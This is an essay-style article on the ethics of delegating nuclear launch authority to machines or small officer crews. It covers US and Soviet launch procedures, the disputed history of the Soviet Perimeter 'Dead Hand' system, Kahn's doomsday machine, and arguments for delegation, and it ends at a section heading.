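# The ethics of delegating nuclear launch authority to machines and small hidden crews

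## What launch authority is, and the moral terms used to judge its delegation

Launch authority is the recognised power to order the use of nuclear weapons. The historian Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, finds that practically every nuclear-armed state now gives this power to one person, the head of state. (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications.) An enemy who kills the leader, or cuts the lines that carry the order, may leave the weapons intact but nobody entitled to fire them. Some states have therefore made it possible to launch without a new order from the leader. A machine may trigger the launch, a few officers in a bunker or a submarine may decide on it, or a commander may open an instruction that the leader wrote beforehand.

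Delegation is any arrangement in which someone or something other than the national leader can bring about a launch without a new order from that leader. The moral dispute is over whether a state may delegate at all, and whether the same objections apply to a machine and to a handful of officers.

### From warning to launch

The United States has released more about its launch procedure than any other nuclear power, so the American sequence is the usual model. Knight-Boyle (2025) traces it in *All the King's Weapons*, written for the Federation of American Scientists. It begins with a warning from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of rocket engines almost at once and send the data to the air defence command in Colorado, a command centre in the Pentagon, and Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces. Ground radars, which work on a different physical principle, can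 confirm the missiles about ten minutes after launch. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, a missile from Russia needs around thirty minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine close to the coast perhaps half that.

The warning teams next assess whether the attack is real and report how confident they are. Officers bring increasingly senior people into a conference call, and the president joins if the evidence holds up. Advisers sometimes fail to join in time. Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns for the abolition of nuclear weapons, points out that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

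The president alone makes the decision, and neither Congress nor the generals can overrule it. A military aide carries a book of prepared strike options. The president may pick one, ask for something different, or wait for the warheads to land. Analysts usually estimate the time for all this at under ten minutes. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, gives six minutes or less for some situations, after a briefing that may last thirty seconds.

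The president then gives the order, reading out a code from a card called the "biscuit" to prove his or her identity. The Pentagon centre turns the choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the strike plan, the launch time, codes that authenticate the message and codes that unlock the weapons. This can take as little as a minute.

The crews act last. *Launching Missiles*, from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, describes how crews in the older Minuteman II system heard an alarm and then a coded message over loudspeakers, verified the message, and unlocked a small red safe. Today's land-based missiles are grouped in squadrons of fifty, each controlled by five two-officer crews. A crew "votes" for the launch by turning its keys, and two votes are enough, so the missiles would launch even if the other six officers refused. A submarine launch reportedly needs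 four people and about fifteen minutes. No one can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

In Blair's account, the Pentagon centre and its alternates, not the president, hold the codes that the crews check. When the codes match, the crews assume that the president gave the order, but they can verify only that the message came from a place with the right codes. Everything below the president would run the same way if somebody else had made the choice. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, distinguishes between ability and authority, since officers may have the ability to use nuclear weapons without having the authority.

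### Which step changes hands

A state delegates launch authority when it transfers the decision to launch. Sensors already provide most of the warning, and in every state military operators rather than the leader carry out the final step, but neither practice transfers that decision. Wellerstein adds that someone must first hold the authority and then pass it down. An officer who fires under a standing grant, with its conditions met, is therefore exercising delegated authority, while one who fires the same missiles at the same targets on a private impulse is usurping it.

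Delegating the decision also changes the steps before and after it. If a senior commander receives it, that commander must still send an order and crews must still obey it, so a launch needs the cooperation of several people in different places. If the crew receives it, the same people weigh the evidence and turn the keys, so there is no separate check. If the decision goes to a device wired to the missiles, the decision, order and action become a single event.

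### Why states delegate

Nuclear deterrence rests largely on the second strike, which is a state's nuclear retaliation after a nuclear attack. The enemy has to believe this retaliation will come. A decapitating strike aims to prevent retaliation by killing the state's leaders, or cutting their communications, before they can order it.

One answer is launch on warning, which means launching when sensors report incoming missiles, before any has exploded. *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) describes the American version as a capability to respond before an attack destroys most of the forces, the command system "and even the president". Launch on warning keeps the decision with the leader but leaves only minutes to make it. The alternative is to "ride out" the attack and reply with whatever survives. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* explains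 that American policy also permits this. Riding out has become easier to contemplate because most American warheads are on submarines that an attacker cannot hit in a first strike. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* argues that, for this reason, deterrence no longer needs a quick launch of land-based missiles.

But a submarine protects the weapon, not the person who may order its use. Blair notes that the submarine force can wait months for direction from higher authority, but that helps only if some higher authority survives to give it. Among states that fear losing that authority, the Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* says some cannot let their force "fail impotent".

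Legal succession does not obviously fill the gap. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers point out that the American line of succession runs from the vice president through two congressional leaders to the cabinet, that a nuclear attack could kill or isolate many of them at once, and that few of them would be ready to manage a nuclear war. Pre-delegation is meant to address this problem by giving named officers launch authority in advance, valid under stated conditions. American presidents used it for much of the Cold War.

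The drawbacks of such arrangements are clearest in what specialists call the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always fire when the proper authority orders it, even after a surprise attack, and must never fire otherwise. Measures that serve one aim tend to weaken the other. In Arceneaux's examples, letting lower commanders use the weapons speeds the response to an attack but removes layers of authorisation that would stop an unwanted launch. Heavy central oversight guards against an unwanted launch but makes the arsenal slower to use and more exposed to pre-emption and decapitation.

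Feaver and Geers add a third demand, firm civilian control, and show why pre-delegation conflicts with two of the three. Pre-delegation is meant for cases when nobody can reach the president, so it cannot depend on a code that only the president's side can send. The commander must hold everything that a legitimate order requires, and so could make an illegitimate order look legitimate to everyone further down the chain of command. The remaining safeguard is the commander's integrity. The nuclear services invest a great deal in it, but Feaver and Geers still do not treat the risk that it fails as negligible. A device with launch authority cannot exceed its instructions out of ambition or panic, but it will act on a faulty sensor reading if the reading meets its rule.

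Timing also affects the size of the risk. Arceneaux classifies states by whether they pass the physical ability to launch down to commanders in peacetime, early in a crisis, or late in one. (He calls this transfer "delegation", a broader use of the term than delegation of launch authority.) Transfer in peacetime leaves the weapons constantly open to accident and misuse. Transfer early in a crisis avoids that constant exposure, but commanders gain the ability to fire just as confusion is spreading, and the enemy may interpret the preparations as a sign of attack. Waiting until late in a crisis carries the least risk of unwanted use, but also the greatest risk that the state will be unable to retaliate.

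### Human control, and who or what receives the decision

Debates about automated weapons describe human control in terms of a loop. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* uses the US Department of Defense definition, under which a human is in the loop when the system requires a human operator to select specific targets and authorise the attack on them. A human on the loop can stop an automated action, but the action can begin without them. Under full automation, no person has either role.

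In the case of retaliation, the first description fits a missile crew that must turn its keys before anything can launch. The second would fit an officer who watches a countdown and can switch it off, but only before it ends, because nobody can call a missile back. Full automation gives automated retaliation, in which sensors and preset rules trigger a launch with no human decision after someone has switched the system on.

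These terms specify whether a person takes part, but not which person. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the Soviet system Perimeter, which watched for a nuclear attack and passed launch authority to a lower-level officer if it could not reach the leadership. On that description, a human stayed in the loop, but the national leader did not. A government could therefore sincerely promise human control and still delegate launch authority extensively.

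It helps to sort delegation by recipient instead. A device applies a rule, which need not involve artificial intelligence. Schwartz and Horowitz contrast hard-coded systems such as Perimeter with machine-learning programs whose workings even their operators might not understand. The designers of a hard-coded system can specify exactly which readings will cause a launch, but they cannot add an exception for a case nobody foresaw.

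A crew can make that exception. Launch authority may be delegated to a general with a staff, or to a duty crew, the few officers on shift who can carry out a launch or, under delegation, decide on one. People can doubt an instrument and notice what the planners left out, but they can also exceed their instructions or refuse them. Feaver and Geers describe the resulting difficulty in drafting the conditions for delegation, which need some implied flexibility to work in circumstances that planners can only dimly imagine, even though wide latitude with nuclear weapons is the last thing a government wants.

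The remaining recipient is whoever opens a leader's written instructions. The familiar example is the letters that British prime ministers write for the commanders of missile submarines. The leader still makes the decision, but does so while alive and at peace, without knowing who will attack, on what scale or in what circumstances. A commander who reads an instruction to retaliate doesn't set the policy but must still choose whether to obey. If the leader has written only "use your own judgement", the leader has pre-delegated the decision to the commander. Real systems can also combine these types of delegation, for instance when a device enables a crew to act.

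### The moral vocabulary

Judging by consequences means comparing the expected results of policies, with each outcome weighted by its likelihood. Consequentialists, who hold that nothing else ultimately matters, have no objection in principle to a machine that launches missiles. They ask whether having it leads to fewer deaths. Let *p* be the yearly chance of an enemy attack, *A* the harm that attack does, *r* the chance that retaliation follows and *R* the harm of the retaliation. Expected yearly harm without delegation is then *p*(*A* + *rR*). Delegation should lower *p*, but it raises *r* and adds some yearly chance *e* of a launch that no attack provoked, with harm *M*. To use invented figures, suppose delegation halves the chance of attack from 0.002 to 0.001 and raises the chance of retaliation from 0.5 to 1. Suppose also that each side's strike does one unit of harm and that a mistaken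 launch draws a full reply, so *M* is two units. Expected harm is then 0.003 without delegation and 0.002 + 2*e* with it. Delegation reduces expected harm only if it adds less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of a mistaken launch per year. Much of the difficulty in applying this test is that nobody knows the true values.

Others judge by duties and prohibitions. On this view, which philosophers call deontological, some acts are wrong even when they would prevent something worse, and the standard example is deliberately killing innocent people. Some deontologists admit no exceptions. Others think a prohibition gives way when the alternative is catastrophic enough, which makes nuclear war an awkward case for them. Deontologists typically care about distinctions that the sum above leaves out, such as the distinction between killing people and failing to save them, or between intending a death and merely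 foreseeing it. So even if the figure for *e* is favourable, they will want to know who does the killing in a delegated launch, what the leader intended in setting it up, and whether it is permissible to place a junior officer under a standing order to kill on that scale.

Just-war thinking also supplies narrower rules for the conduct of war, and the law of armed conflict has adopted much of it. Distinction requires attackers to target combatants and military objects, never civilians as such. Proportionality forbids an attack on a legitimate target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. It does not permit a state to do whatever its enemy has done. Necessity limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires. The Congressional Research Service lists all three as tests of a lawful launch order, and Knight-Boyle reports that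 lawyers review the strike options during planning. Blair doubts the rigour of that review, since the American plans contained more than 1,500 aim-points, many hundreds of them inside cities. Delegation seems to make proportionality harder to judge, because it depends on the military advantage available at the time, and someone writing a letter or designing a device beforehand cannot know what advantage, if any, will remain once the state has lost its government. Still, an ordinary launch also relies on options that lawyers cleared long before, and a president with six minutes to decide is very unlikely to reassess them.

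That last point is a warning against blaming delegation for the faults of nuclear deterrence in general. A state that deters by nuclear threat is already prepared to kill enormous numbers of civilians, and already exposes its own people and everyone else to the risk of a mistake. If it retaliated with the same missiles against the same cities, the number of dead there would be the same whether a living president gave the order or a device followed a rule. An objection that applies equally to both cases is an objection to deterrence. An objection to delegation has to rest on something that changes when the decision moves from the president to the device. That move may well change the chance of a launch when no attack has taken place, and the possibility that somebody decides against launching at the last moment.

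## Systems that have delegated a nuclear launch

The Soviet system Perimeter, which by Russian accounts is still in service, is the usual example of a machine with launch authority. It was meant to let the country fire its missiles after an attack had killed its leaders. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) raises the possibility that Perimeter could have launched the entire arsenal as soon as its sensors registered an attack, with no human control, which would make it automated retaliation. Other accounts leave the decision to a few officers in a bunker. In that case, Perimeter was a form of pre-delegation in which a machine determined when the officers' authority began.

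It is hard to choose between these descriptions because the public evidence is mostly the recollections of retired officers and engineers, who contradict each other. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, found practically nothing in official sources about how the system works.

### The ordinary Soviet launch procedure

Perimeter was a way to bypass the ordinary Soviet launch procedure, which differed from the American one. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) traces that procedure to the late 1960s, when rival missile design bureaus were promoting different nuclear strategies and a government commission had to choose between them. The commission recommended that the Soviet Union ride out an attack before retaliating. Planners considered launch on warning but rejected it, partly because the Soviet Union had no radars far enough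 forward to detect missiles early.

Riding out an attack requires a command system that still works afterwards, though it need not reach many missiles. A Soviet document that Podvig cites estimated that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The designers also wanted to prevent an unauthorised launch, which they decided should be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

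Podvig explains that in peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the national leadership sent a "preliminary command". After an alarm from the warning system, the duty officer at the General Staff, the central military command, would set up a conference call. The call probably had to include the general secretary of the Communist Party, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would use portable terminals to send the preliminary command, which connected the channels that could carry a launch order. Because this command did not itself launch anything, the leaders could send it on evidence that would not have justified a launch.

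The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then, the leaders could decide not to retaliate. Podvig thinks they might have assumed that a single missile, or even a single explosion, was an accident and not responded.

Podvig also considers it almost certain that the general secretary, unlike an American president, could not order a launch alone. In Russia today, according to Ryabikhin, permission to use nuclear weapons requires a code from at least two of three briefcases, which belong to the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, the command system also would not transmit a launch order until it had received a "missile attack" signal from the warning network. To strike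 first, the leader and the defence minister would both have had to order staff at the central command post to generate that signal by hand.

### How launch authority would reach the bunker

The 2001 chapter gives three conditions for a launch without the leader:

- The equipment must confirm that it has lost contact with the leader.
- Detectors of seismic shocks and other effects must record nuclear explosions on national territory.
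- The leader must already have authorised this kind of retaliation, probably at the same time as the preliminary command.

The General Staff's central command post, or a reserve post elsewhere, can then launch with its own codes. Podvig's later paper describes a stricter test for a reserve post, whose officers must first establish that both the leadership and the central command post are gone.

Valery Yarynich described the sequence in more detail to the journalist Nicholas Thompson. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action* identifies Yarynich as a former colonel in the Strategic Rocket Forces and the General Staff who helped build Perimeter. In Thompson's 2009 *Wired* account, Perimeter lay semi-dormant until a senior official switched it on in a crisis. It then monitored a network of seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet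 soil.

If the readings indicated an explosion, the system would check for working links to the General Staff's war room. If the links worked and no further sign of attack appeared for a period that Thompson puts at between fifteen minutes and an hour, the system would shut down, because officials who could order a counterattack were presumably still alive. If the links were down, launch authority would pass immediately to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the usual layers of command. Yarynich argued that the system gave leaders a reason to wait instead of launching on an uncertain warning.

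These checks cannot establish that the leaders are dead, because a nuclear explosion could cut the line to the General Staff without killing the leaders. If they judged the explosion to be an accident, they might have had no way to tell the bunker. On Thompson's description, the rules would then have given the duty crew authority to launch a retaliation that the living leaders did not want.

David Hoffman, who named his 2009 book on the Cold War arms race after the Dead Hand, describes the bunker as a globe deep underground with three duty officers inside. In his account, a Soviet leader who was unsure whether missiles were coming could press a button to delegate the decision. If an attack then destroyed the Kremlin and killed the leadership, the three officers would have to decide whether to launch.

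Podvig is more cautious, writing that it is unknown how much autonomy the officers at the reserve post had. They may have been free to weigh the evidence, or they may have had standing orders to launch once the conditions were met. A human would be in the loop in both cases, but the officers would have had a decision to make only in the first.

### From the bunker to the missiles

After a nuclear attack, the crew might have no working cables or radio stations, so Perimeter used command rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. According to the 2001 chapter, the rockets would broadcast the launch order and authorisation codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they flew over the missile fields. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their own crews. Submarines and bombers could probably receive the signal too.

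Whether such rockets involve delegation depends on who or what may launch them. A living leader can use them to send an order when other channels have failed. The United States had a similar relay, the Emergency Rocket Communications System.

Perimeter's direct link to the silos removes a safeguard, however. An American squadron needs two crews to vote for a launch, but the officers in Perimeter's command post could be the last people able to stop a launch from the silos. If one crew there decided to retaliate, no other crew would have to agree.

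Delegation may also have changed the targets. Vitalii Katayev, a former senior adviser on strategic arms in the Communist Party's Central Committee, said in 1993 that the plan for using Perimeter assumed the land-based missiles would be re-aimed from enemy missiles to economic and infrastructure targets. If he was right, a launch through Perimeter might not have killed the same people as a launch on the leader's order.

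### Whether a machine could launch by itself

Much of the testimony on this question comes from interviews with former Soviet officials for a 1995 study by BDM, a Pentagon contractor. The National Security Archive made the interviews public in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). The records are uneven because many officials disliked tape recorders and interviewers wrote some summaries from notes or memory.

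The clearest claim of full automation appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), which records a December 1992 interview with General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces. Korobushin described an existing system that would launch all the remaining missiles even if an attack had destroyed every command centre and killed every leader. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger command rockets in specially hardened silos, without anyone needing to push a button. When Hines asked whether an earthquake might trigger the system by accident, Korobushin replied that it was not on and was to be activated only in a crisis.

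Katayev gave Hines a similar description in June 1993, but he distinguished between the rockets and their triggers. The central command could launch the rockets with an ordinary order, or a decision-maker at the centre could release a block and leave the launch to automatic triggers, which responded to light, seismic shock, radiation or changes in atmospheric density. Katayev used the name "Dead Hand" only for this second mechanism, and he expected all the decision-makers to be dead by the time it launched the rockets.

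Viktor Surikov, an engineer with more than thirty years' experience of missiles and related systems, contradicted them both. In a September 1993 interview with Hines and colleagues, he said that he and his subordinates had designed the sensor trigger. The director of his institute and the party secretary for military industry approved the idea, but Marshal Akhromeev, who became chief of the General Staff in September 1984, rejected it, and the trigger was never built. According to Surikov, Akhromeev rejected it on the recommendation of Korobushin, the general who had told Hines that the system was in place.

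General Andrian Danilevich, assistant for doctrine and strategy to successive chiefs of the General Staff from 1984 to 1990, also said that the Soviet Union had rejected automatic triggers. He said the Soviets considered them too dangerous, and no longer needed them once they had effective early warning and missiles that could launch quickly.

Korobushin's and Katayev's accounts are not independent, because Korobushin gave his interview in Katayev's office and Katayev took part. The interviewers usually tried to question officials alone to prevent this kind of influence. Katayev's firmest statement was that the system was "definitely operational by the early 1980s", but he was answering a question about the missiles and may have meant only the command rockets. Even that date is early, since Ryabikhin reports that the Russian defence ministry says Perimeter entered service in 1986.

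Surikov was in a good position to know what had happened to his own design, and had little obvious reason to invent its rejection. Danilevich supports him, and another general, Iurii Kirshin, told Hines that Danilevich was among the best-informed officers on strategy. Kirshin thought that Korobushin knew the technical side well but might not know the context of the orders he carried out. But whether anyone had connected sensors to the command rockets is a technical question, and Korobushin had been responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, so it is difficult to dismiss his testimony as ignorance.

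Bruce Blair's description changed over time. In 1993, *The New York Times* reported an account by Blair, then at the Brookings Institution, of a system that military officials would switch on with a coded message in a crisis. If sensors then detected a nuclear attack on Moscow and contact with the top commanders was lost, the system would signal the command rockets to launch. The newspaper's summary did not include a decision by a bunker crew. In 2007, the writer Ron Rosenbaum quoted Blair calling the retaliation "semi-automatic", which leaves more room for a crew's decision.

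The documents Podvig cites support Surikov and Danilevich. These documents suggest that Soviet officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode for a "threatening period", and that Moscow would have notified the adversary when it activated the mode. Presumably the officials hoped the notice would discourage a decapitating strike. According to Podvig, the documents also show that the idea lacked enough support among the leadership and that the command system never worked this way. He concludes that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation before a launch.

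The 2001 chapter describes an automatic design that worked differently from Surikov's. The leader could have activated Perimeter after a warning of the first signs of attack. If no order to stop arrived within a set time, the command rockets would launch. This would have ensured retaliation if the leader died, and allowed a living leader to cancel it after a false alarm. But if the cancellation failed to get through, the rockets would still have launched. According to the chapter, Soviet decision-makers considered the possibility that nobody could stop the process, and by all indications they never deployed the automatic version. Hoffman also says the Soviets drew up a fully automatic design and then thought it "absolutely crazy".

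Ryabikhin reports that designers of the early-warning system originally planned a visual channel through which an operator would help evaluate satellite warnings, but later removed it. They argued that highly qualified specialists had developed and tested the algorithm, while operators had less training and their emotions could affect their work. The operator could still use a separate channel to argue that a warning was mistaken. The evidence suggests that the leadership did not accept the same reasoning for the launch itself.

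The officers in the bunker would probably have made the final decision. The agreement among later accounts is weaker evidence for this than it might appear, because several rely on Yarynich. Thompson interviewed him at length, the 2001 chapter draws on his earlier writings, and Podvig cites his book for the conditions under which a reserve post could launch. Still, Surikov, Danilevich and the documents also support this conclusion.

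A study of inadvertent nuclear conflict by the American research organisation RAND describes Dead Hand as an automated system that permits a launch without oversight or real-time commands from the national leadership. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the bunker-crew account, since the officers in the bunker are not the national leadership. The study lists Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war.

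The witnesses agree that the Soviet Union developed command rockets to carry launch orders. Those who describe a working system say that someone had to activate it before it could be used. None of the witnesses describes a device that stood ready in peacetime to launch on its own.

### What is known about Perimeter today

Ryabikhin notes that in 2011 General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates a November 2018 report on its modernisation by the Russian news agency Interfax. In the same report, Viktor Yesin, who had led the main staff of the rocket forces in the 1990s, said that Russia might adopt a doctrine of pre-emptive strikes if the United States deployed missiles in Europe. In 2025 the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev referred to the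 system, also known as the Dead Hand, in an online threat, and Donald Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions in response.

These statements leave unclear whether a person would still make the final decision. Ryabikhin repeats a claim that the system's central component uses artificial intelligence software, but says it is unconfirmed. He also describes a newer command system, due for introduction after 2016, that would send combat orders directly to missile launchers. Perimeter may therefore no longer be the only system that does this.

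Russia's published doctrine has also changed. Podvig notes that the 2020 version allows Russia to use nuclear weapons once it has reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against it or its allies. A 2024 amendment extended this to a massive launch of air and space weapons. Podvig does not think this makes launch on warning Russia's preferred option. The reasons Soviet planners favoured waiting still apply, and he suspects the basic procedures remain the same.

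### How Perimeter compares with other delegation

The officers at Perimeter's reserve post could not use their launch authority without the preliminary command. This avoided the weakness that Feaver and Geers identified in American pre-delegation, which gave commanders authority they could use in peacetime. But if a surprise attack had killed the Soviet leadership before anyone sent the command, the officers would have been unable to retaliate.

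According to the 2001 chapter, the leader could send the preliminary command during a crisis, even without an alarm. This would protect against a sudden strike, but it would also satisfy one of the conditions for a delegated launch while the leaders were still trying to avoid a war. The letters that British prime ministers write in advance for submarine commanders do not depend on such a signal.

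Podvig finds that the Soviet Union never tried to communicate the basic principles of its nuclear procedures to the United States, including the emphasis on delayed retaliation and the protections against decapitation. Specialists began publishing articles about Perimeter in the early 1990s, but the system remained obscure. ABC News reports that James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, replied "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that" when Thompson described it to him.

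The table compares the ordinary Soviet procedure with the two versions of delegation.

| Arrangement | Who or what decides | On what information | Who knew | Whether anyone could revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary launch | The general secretary, probably with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff | A warning, normally followed by confirmed nuclear explosions | Soviet leaders and command staff; Moscow did not explain the principles to Washington | The leaders could decline to retaliate until they gave the launch order |
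| Perimeter with a bunker crew | The duty crew, with an unknown degree of discretion | Sensor readings of explosions, lost contact with the leadership, and the leader's prior authorisation | A secret system until specialists wrote about it in the early 1990s | In Yarynich's account, it shut down if the General Staff link survived and no further signs of attack appeared |
| Fully automatic mode, apparently never used | A preset rule, after the leader had activated it | Sensor readings in one design; the absence of a stop order in another | One proposal would have notified the adversary on activation | In the timed design, a stop order could cancel the launch if it arrived in time |

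## The case for delegation

Two arguments support delegating launch authority. The credibility argument is that an enemy has less reason to attempt a decapitating strike if killing the leaders will not stop retaliation. The time argument is that a leader need not launch on a doubtful warning if retaliation will follow a real attack anyway. A secret system offers only the second benefit, because it cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it but can still give the leader a reason to wait. This makes Soviet secrecy about Perimeter a little easier to understand.

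### Retaliation that the enemy cannot prevent

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* presents the strategist Albert Wohlstetter's thesis that a state deters attack with the forces it would have left after an enemy's first strike, rather than those it has beforehand. Somebody or something with the authority to launch must also survive, and delegation provides for this by placing that authority where the attack may not reach it.

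Survivors of a nuclear attack might choose not to retaliate, because killing the attacker's people would not bring anyone back and might provoke another strike. An attacker who expects this could gamble on their restraint. The economist Thomas Schelling's work on commitment addresses this problem. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, use his example of two drivers heading straight for each other, where the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A device with launch authority would bind a government in the same way, because it would follow its rule even if retaliation had become pointless, whereas an officer in a bunker could still decide against it.

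Schelling also described a way to use a threat that nobody would rationally carry out. Suppose two climbers are roped together near a cliff edge. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, making a fatal slip more likely, until the other gives way. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Delegating launch authority to military commanders can work the same way, because it raises the risk that an officer will launch when the leader would not have wanted it.

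These two ways of making a threat credible differ morally. A government that relies on commitment would like its system never to misfire, and can honestly call accidents an unwanted side effect. A government that practises brinkmanship can't reasonably say the same, because its leverage comes from the possibility of an accident.

A duty crew may deter a decapitating strike nearly as well as a machine. Suppose, with invented figures, that the attacker thinks a crew has a 70 per cent chance of retaliating and a machine a 99 per cent chance. A decapitating strike is worthwhile only if no retaliation follows, and a 70 per cent chance of national destruction is ample reason not to try it. The extra 29 points matter more when the threat is hard to believe, such as a threat to start a nuclear war over a neighbour's territory.

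There is little evidence that delegation has ever deterred a strike on a country's leadership. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) claim that after the United States learned of Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. If so, delegation made the threat of retaliation credible at least once. But the claim is hard to reconcile with James Woolsey's disbelief, reported by ABC News, when he heard about the system.

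### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, took the credibility argument to its extreme in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), an abridged extract in *Air Force Magazine*, describes a hypothetical device that could destroy all human life and might cost $10 billion. Its owners would bury it, perhaps thousands of feet underground, and connect it to a computer that received signals from hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set the device off. A Soviet leader who ordered such an attack would therefore kill himself and his whole population.

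According to the Hudson Institute, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The doomsday machine is frightening, and it is inexorable because nobody can interrupt it. Kahn thought it maximised the chance of deterrence working. It would be fairly cheap. In an extract published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW, Kahn's former RAND colleague Daniel Ellsberg recalls Kahn writing that he could design such a device and that it could be ready within ten years. On accidents, Kahn set aside the possibility of coding errors for the sake of argument, though he called it an important technical consideration.

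The machine fails on control because, as Kahn wrote, when deterrence breaks down it "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Removing the computer and giving decision-makers reliable control of the device would fix only the second fault. Kahn thought the result would still be unacceptable, because neither NATO nor the United States would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the entire world. That objection applies to a duty crew as well as to a computer, and it grows with the size of the arsenal the crew has authority over.

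Kahn's "Homicide Pact Machine" is closer to anything that governments have considered. If deterrence failed, the two countries would automatically destroy each other, but not the rest of humanity. Kahn found many of the same drawbacks in it, in a less extreme form. Its main advantage was that a country would not be killing itself with its own equipment, which he thought mattered more to policy-makers than to intellectuals. The fully automatic mode that the Soviet leadership apparently rejected would have been a machine of this kind.

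Kahn also imagined extending the doomsday machine to lesser provocations. The United States would publish a list of forbidden Soviet acts and give the computer enough information about world affairs to detect a violation. If it detected one, it would blow up the world. Kahn expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine. The two lists would almost certainly conflict, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side to build one. He added that many people would regard building a doomsday machine as the most provoking act short of an attack. The example is deliberately absurd, but it illustrates a real difficulty with delegation, which is that if both sides irrevocably commit themselves to incompatible demands, neither can back down.

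Kahn believed that most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or accommodate an enemy to the point of surrender, than buy a doomsday machine. His objection depends on deterrence sometimes failing, because the machine's response would matter only if it did. If failure is possible, the deterrent most likely to prevent an attack may not be the best one to own.

### Time to doubt a warning

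A RAND scenario illustrates the problem the time argument is meant to solve. A Russian satellite detects flares in a region with American missile bases. They could be launches, fires at oil or gas facilities, or sunlight reflected off high clouds. Orbital debris then hits the satellite, and it stops transmitting. The warning officers must quickly decide what to tell their leaders, without knowing whether somebody has sabotaged the satellite.

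A leader who launches at this point may start a nuclear war over a gas fire, but one who waits may die before giving the order. Yarynich claimed that Perimeter made waiting safer, because the bunker crew could still retaliate if the attack was real and the leader was killed, and no missiles would have been launched if the warning was false. Lowther and McGiffin renewed their proposal in 2024 in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. They acknowledged that accounts of Perimeter differ, but described a similar purpose, which was to let Soviet leaders ride out a first strike without losing the ability to deliver a second.

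Delegation relieves the pressure to fire early only if enough weapons will survive a first strike. It preserves the power to order a launch, but it doesn't protect missiles in their silos, so a leader who expects to lose most of the force still has a reason to fire early. So does a leader who wants to destroy enemy missiles before they launch, rather than only retaliate.

The leader must also trust the system, which seems hard to do without a realistic test. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a test in November 1984 in which a command rocket relayed a launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test range in Kamchatka. A successful test like this shows that the relay works in peacetime, but it is weaker evidence that the relay would work after several hundred nuclear explosions.

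Above all, the delegated system must launch only on better evidence than the leader has. Perimeter required signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If a device launches when sensors report incoming missiles, the leader gains nothing by waiting, because the device acts on the same doubtful warning that the leader was trying to check. The time argument therefore supports a system that waits for explosions, but not automated launch on warning.

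Even a system that waits for explosions becomes more dangerous once it is activated. In Blair's account, the activating message was "fail deadly" because it contained part of the unlock codes that normally prevented lower commanders from launching without authority. Activation removed this barrier during a crisis, however much discretion the bunker crew had. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but "clearly increases in a nuclear crisis".

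A crisis also makes the system's two warning signs more likely to appear together without a decapitating strike. Communications fail under heavy use or conventional bombing, and forces on alert move their own warheads around, which risks an accident. An adversary who detects the activation may take it as preparation for a first strike. Whether activating the system helps depends on whether the greater danger is a frightened leader launching on a false warning or a bunker receiving authority by mistake. A leader already determined to wait gains very little from activation and still takes on the added risk.

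American pre-delegation avoided the activation problem because commanders held standing launch authority. It also required no crisis message that an adversary could misread. Blair wrote that these commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with national authorities and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, conditions much like Perimeter's. He described the American arrangement as having less technical gadgetry but spreading launch authority more widely.

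### The proposal for an American dead hand

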